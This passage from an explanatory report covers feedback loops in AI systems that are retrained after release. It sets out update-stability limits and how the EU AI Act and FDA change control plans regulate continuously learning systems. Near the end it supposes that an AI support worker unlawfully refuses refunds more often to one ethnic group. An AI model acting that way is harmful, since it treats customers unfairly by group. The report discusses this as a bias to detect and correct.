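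In this simple model, where each version continues from the last, the swings die out only if each update removes less than a fraction 2 sin(π/(4k + 2)) of the measured excess, where *k* is the age of the data in rounds and the angle is in radians. This limit is about 62% for data two rounds old. With five-hour updates and feedback that takes two weeks, the data is 67 rounds old and the limit falls to about 2.3%. When feedback is slow, frequent updates must therefore be very small for the swings to die out.

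Cursor may face this problem as its agents take on longer jobs. Jackson and colleagues expect users to return only every few hours or less often. By the time a user reacts, a newer version may have replaced the one that did the work. The data would then no longer be on-policy, which would weaken the argument for five-hour rounds.

An operator could combine the two approaches by updating quickly within a fixed distance of a reference model and moving the reference only after slower checks. The operator could fix broken tool calls the same day, but a change in tone would have to wait for results from the holdback group. This would limit slow harms but not prevent them, because customers would be using the fast versions before the slower checks finished.

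### European rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest product requirements on "high-risk" systems. These include AI in certain regulated products that need an outside safety assessment, such as medical devices. They also include systems for specified purposes in eight areas, which the law firm Arthur Cox lists as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

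Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, and must address any such loops with suitable measures (European Commission, *Article 15*). The article prescribes no particular technique or numerical limit. A loop that made a system equally worse for everyone might not count as biased, but the system would still have to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats feedback loops as one cause of shifting data, along with ordinary changes such as a new X-ray machine. Article 15 also mentions backup and fail-safe plans, which could include a rollback procedure, and calls for measures against data poisoning where appropriate.

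Before selling a high-risk system, its provider (the company legally responsible for it) must complete a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation.

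The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble, describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". It is unclear whether this covers a model that engineers retrain and release every week. The answer may matter little, because the Act's general definition of a substantial modification excludes changes that the initial assessment foresaw. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, adds that changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment. A provider therefore can't just declare that its system will keep learning and treat every resulting change as approved.

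These rules fit composite systems poorly. In a hypothetical example from CERRE, a hospital connects four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's surgical risk, and its score influences a second system that advises on anaesthetic doses and a third that sets alarm thresholds on the ward. The fourth manages beds. The risk system's vendor recalibrates its model on newer patients, following a plan it declared in advance, which improves accuracy for elderly patients. The update is probably not a substantial modification. But a given score now indicates a different level of risk, so the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the alarm system. CERRE leaves open how the law should divide responsibility.

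*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, may help in some such cases. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its models, tools and components, specifying the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The rule might not cover the hospital's vendors, because they sell separate systems that the hospital itself connected.

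Providers must also monitor high-risk systems after release, following a plan that forms part of the technical documentation. The Act's preamble, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX*, calls monitoring key to dealing promptly with risks from systems that continue to learn. It also says providers should have a way to report serious incidents to the authorities. The European Commission must publish guidance on the monitoring plan, with a template, by 2 September 2027.

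The main high-risk requirements do not apply yet. The European Union postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the eight areas, citing delays to technical standards and national authorities. For AI in regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. It is debatable whether routine retraining counts as a significant design change, so an operator that continuously retrains its product cannot safely assume that the exemption will last.

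### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices that use AI, described in its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their effects.

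The FDA reviews the plan as part of the manufacturer's application to sell the device. The manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Some changes still require a new application, and rules on labelling and quality systems continue to apply.

Suppose a manufacturer wants to retrain an X-ray model every month. Its plan could allow new images from the same types of machine and require each version to meet fixed minimums for sensitivity and specificity. Comparing each version only with the previous one would risk the gradual decline that Feng and colleagues simulated. A plan for one device could also miss effects on other devices, so the problem in the European hospital example could arise in an American hospital too.

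### Products outside both sets of rules

Most products with documented loops probably fall outside both the FDA's plans and the EU's high-risk requirements. Coding assistants, companion characters and shop support are not medical devices, and their ordinary uses are not in the EU's eight high-risk areas. Other laws still apply, including data protection law and the AI Act's separate duties for the general-purpose models that some of these products use.

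A new use can change a product's legal status. CERRE gives the example of a company that builds a tool for ranking job applicants on top of a general chat system and so becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The same could happen if a shop uploaded a recruitment workflow to the support platform. The original provider normally has to help the new one comply, but the European Union waives this duty if the original provider has clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. The support company could therefore rule this out in its terms and check new workflows for high-risk uses.

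The 2026 amendments also refer to feedback loops in systems that are not high-risk. A new Article 4a allows, but does not require, providers to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct certain harmful biases, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". The processing must be strictly necessary, other data must be inadequate, and the provider must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. If the support company suspected that its worker unlawfully refused refunds more often to one ethnic group, it might be able to use such data to investigate.
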